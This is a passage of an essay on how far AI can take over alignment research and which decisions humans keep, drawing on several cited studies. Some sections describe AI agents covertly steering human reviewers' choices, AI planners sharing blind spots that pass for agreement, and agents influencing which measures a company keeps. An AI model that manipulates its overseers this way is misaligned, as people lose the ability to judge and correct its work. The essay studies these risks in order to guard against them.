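A human planner also has to be good enough at planning. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth compares people who want AI to solve alignment to the client in a comedy sketch. The client asks an expert to draw seven mutually perpendicular red lines, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. At most two lines on a flat sheet can be mutually perpendicular, and green ink doesn't draw red lines. The expert tries to explain this, but the client concludes that the job is possible in principle.

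Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main limit on what people can outsource. As in his argument about HCH, a client who doesn't know the field can't tell a good expert from a confident bad one. Worse, the client may not notice that the work has failed, so trying again doesn't help.

In his example, a person asks an early language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. The model only continues the text as a web page might. A colleague inspects its internal workings and finds no attempt to deceive anyone, so their manager trusts the answer. But the answer has nothing to do with whether people would be happy, even though the model isn't lying. Developers now train models to answer questions, which makes this particular mistake less likely, and Wentworth expected real failures to be subtler. The narrow definition in the deception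 project would be a subtler failure of the same kind.

Better tools can prevent some mistakes. Wentworth recalls a story about an aircraft whose flap and landing gear levers were identical and side by side, so pilots who had just landed kept retracting the wheels. A small rubber wheel on one lever solved the problem. But somebody had to know about the mistake before designing the fix, and in alignment the designer would need to be an expert too.

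This argument is strongest against letting an AI do the framing. A person who writes the definition of deception and hands out well-specified tasks keeps the part of the work that requires knowing what to ask. But that person still needs to understand the subject, which can take years to learn. Wentworth advises starting now, because even partial understanding makes a client better at spotting bad work.

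A reviewer of Wentworth's essay replied that checking an idea is usually easier than inventing it. For example, the colouring argument for the mutilated chessboard is hard to find but easy to follow. The reviewer added that if this were mostly false, someone who solved alignment would be unable to convince anyone else, and the world doesn't seem to work like that. But the reviewer assumed that people would proceed slowly and think hard about each proposal. A reckless company might ask its AI for advice and carry out whatever reckless plan it suggested.

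The reply is right about many of the workers' tasks. It is less reassuring about framing, because the person checking a definition has to think of what it leaves out. The person also has to be capable of doing the check. A proof may be far easier to check than to find and still be too hard for most managers to check.

### Starting with what people can check

Carlsmith divides research according to how people evaluate it:

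- **Number-go-up research** has a clear measure, such as how often a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief.
- **Normal science** requires judgement about whether an experiment was sound and what it means, but people can test their interpretations with more experiments or check them with mathematics.
- **Conceptual research** offers no such test when people need one, so they have to think and argue. Philosophy and long-range forecasting are his main examples.

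Like the neurotransmitter problem, Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count as conceptual research, however much insight it took, because people could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

Carlsmith proposes automating checkable research first, including much of alignment research, and using it to find better ways of evaluating the rest. For example, researchers could take new results in string theory that an AI hasn't seen and ask physicists from other fields to recover them with the AI's help. If a method such as having two AIs debate each other lets the physicists reach the right answer, it might also help people judge work they can't evaluate on their own. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI assistance helps those people spot them.

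The same test would work for framing. Researchers could give human planners a research plan with a flawed definition and measure whether AI advice makes them more likely to notice the flaw. This would turn part of a conceptual problem into normal science, although planted mistakes may be easier to find than ones nobody has thought of.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI capable of expert-level alignment research without first getting much AI help with conceptual problems. He expects the full path to safe superintelligence to require more conceptual work. Even the case for trusting the first AI capable of this research would be partly conceptual, because someone would have to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement about risk.

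Africa is less optimistic about automating the checkable work first. He thinks the main limit on alignment research is already deciding which questions matter and making them precise, and that AI was unlikely to take over this work within 18 months of March 2026. In three of the five research agendas he reviewed, the researchers said explicitly that they had not found the right precise questions. He admits there is little quantitative evidence on how well AI does this work. If he is right, automating the checkable work first won't remove the largest delay, and experienced people who can choose directions will become more valuable as carrying out the work becomes easier.

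The forecast *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates ten research areas on how readily AI could speed them up. Alignment theory comes last, with 4.0 out of 10, and software that helps AI models act as agents comes first, with 7.4. One reason is that alignment theory has few clear signs of success, scoring 1.4 on that measure, compared with 9.1 for making training more efficient. The author spent about a week on the forecast and is very unsure of the weights, so the order is more informative than the numbers.

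It recommends something close to a human planner. People would write detailed research proposals, supplying much of the insight themselves, and leave the engineering to AI. One commenter thought alignment research might suit this arrangement better than research into more capable AI. Capability researchers may have to wait a month to find out whether an AI can do a month's work, or find a quicker substitute. Many alignment projects could use tasks that take minutes or hours, which short-lived workers can do.

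### Institutions as part of the human share

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, challenges the assumption that more capable AI will produce correspondingly more alignment research. It calls this assumption the "big" version of the claim that AI can automate the field. If the assumption is true, safety work will speed up along with the dangers. Some forecasters conclude from this that most alignment research will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

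The paper argues that structural barriers limit useful work more than a lack of intelligence does, so it recommends building institutional capacity. In the formula, a slow institution adds to *f* however quickly its planners think. For example, a company that needs six weeks to decide whether to adopt a new test for deception can make about four such decisions in 6 months and eight in 12, even if its AI workers finish every task in an afternoon. On this view, waiting until the critical period to create a faster process would use up much of that period.

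Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view of progress in AI capability. It argues that most progress is incremental and depends largely on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments researchers can run and how fast. Both views could be right, since researchers can measure whether a model is faster, while a safety result helps only if an institution understands and acts on it. But nobody has yet measured whether institutions delay alignment research more than a shortage of good ideas does.

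Some delay is also deliberate. A company that spent six weeks examining a new test might discover that the test misses omissions, so removing human steps to speed up research could also remove safety checks.

### Sharing the planning

People and AI could also divide the planning. Three arrangements leave different decisions to people, but AI can still influence those decisions in each one.

| Arrangement | What people decide | What AI decides | How AI can steer people |
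|---|---|---|---|
| AI proposes questions and people choose | Which proposal to fund | Which questions and framings people see | By leaving options out or recommending one |
| Several AI planners work separately and people compare their plans | The broad question, and which plan to follow | How each plan frames and divides the question | By sharing a blind spot that looks like agreement |
| People set only the measures | The definition, the tests and the limits | The direction, methods and division of work | By making some measures look more useful than others |

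**AI proposes and people choose.** Kanke tested whether AI produces options worth choosing from. Six models each read seven recent papers on language technology, proposed small experiments five at a time, ranked them and predicted the results. Another AI then tried to run every experiment, and AI auditors judged them. Of 415 proposals, 194 were sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. About three in five proposals from the four larger models were worthwhile.

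The models were worse at choosing among their own proposals. Their top choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the first proposal each model had written. People might therefore help by choosing, although the study didn't test whether they would choose better. Two of the three auditors were models that had also written proposals.

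Anthropic got a more favourable result for AI when it tested choices within a project. It asked models what to do next at 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course. A judging model that could see how each session turned out preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time. This suggests that a human planner would benefit from hearing the model's proposals, but it doesn't show that the model has better judgement in general, because Anthropic picked moments at which people had chosen badly.

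It is difficult to hear an AI's suggestions without simply following them. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) in which people chose the option their AI agent secretly favoured 86 percent of the time. How much the agent steered them depends on how often they would have chosen that option anyway. If they would have done so half the time, the agent changed about a third of the choices.

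Experience may not protect people. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which estate agents saw property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the prices influenced them as much as they influenced students. The students admitted the influence, while most agents insisted they had relied on professional judgement. A senior researcher might likewise believe they had chosen a recommended definition of deception on its merits.

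As a precaution, people could write down their own question and definition before they see the AI's list. Pistillo and colleagues also suggest slipping deliberately flawed proposals into the list and recording how many of them people reject. Airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. No AI company has published such a test of its human reviewers. A reviewer who suspects a test may also be more careful than usual.

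**Comparing separate AI planners.** Using several planners helps most when their mistakes are independent. Suppose each of three planners has a 30 percent chance of forgetting misleading omissions. If they forget independently, all three do so 2.7 percent of the time (0.3³). Now suppose that a shared blind spot makes all three forget 20 percent of the time, and that in the remaining cases each forgets independently 12.5 percent of the time. Each planner still forgets 30 percent of the time, but all three now do so about 20 percent of the time.

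Kanke's results suggest that shared habits are common. For one paper, the four larger models all proposed the same experiment first, whether they worked alone or as teams. These models came from two companies, so buying planners from different developers may not be enough to avoid shared habits. The models did differ in other ways, though. Two of them produced two thirds of the proposals that were neither obvious nor confined to the original paper.

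Disagreement between planners is therefore more useful to a person than agreement. If one plan counts omissions as deception and two don't, the person learns that there is a decision to make. Three matching plans are much less reassuring than they seem, because they may share an assumption, as ten papers based on one theory do. The planners also have to work separately, and people need to read the plans themselves. If another AI summarizes the plans on one page, people see only the disagreements it includes.

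People also couldn't safely leave the comparison to AI reviewers. When Kirgis and colleagues studied open-ended research by AI agents, the agents' own reviewer mostly gave a "weak reject" to work that human experts rejected outright.

**People set only the measures.** This arrangement leaves people the least work, so it could speed up research the most. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, its models rewrite the code that trains a small AI model, trying to make that code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. People set the goal and the correctness checks in advance, and can then leave the model to work.

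The same arrangement has worked for safety problems with good measures, where adding one experienced researcher's idea made little difference to the agents' results. But Chen and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. They checked only that the agents' methods preserved ability in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so a method could have damaged another ability unnoticed. They also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

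People have to keep setting new measures. Chen and colleagues note that as models improve, benchmarks become too easy and people have to select new test items for each model. People's share of the work could therefore grow as the AI workers get better.

The agents can influence this work without recommending anything. If they quickly reduce false statements but make no progress on misleading omissions, a company that wants to report success has a reason to keep the narrow definition. To resist this, the person in charge of the deception project could commit to a definition before seeing any results, and ask people outside the project to write more tests that the agents never see.
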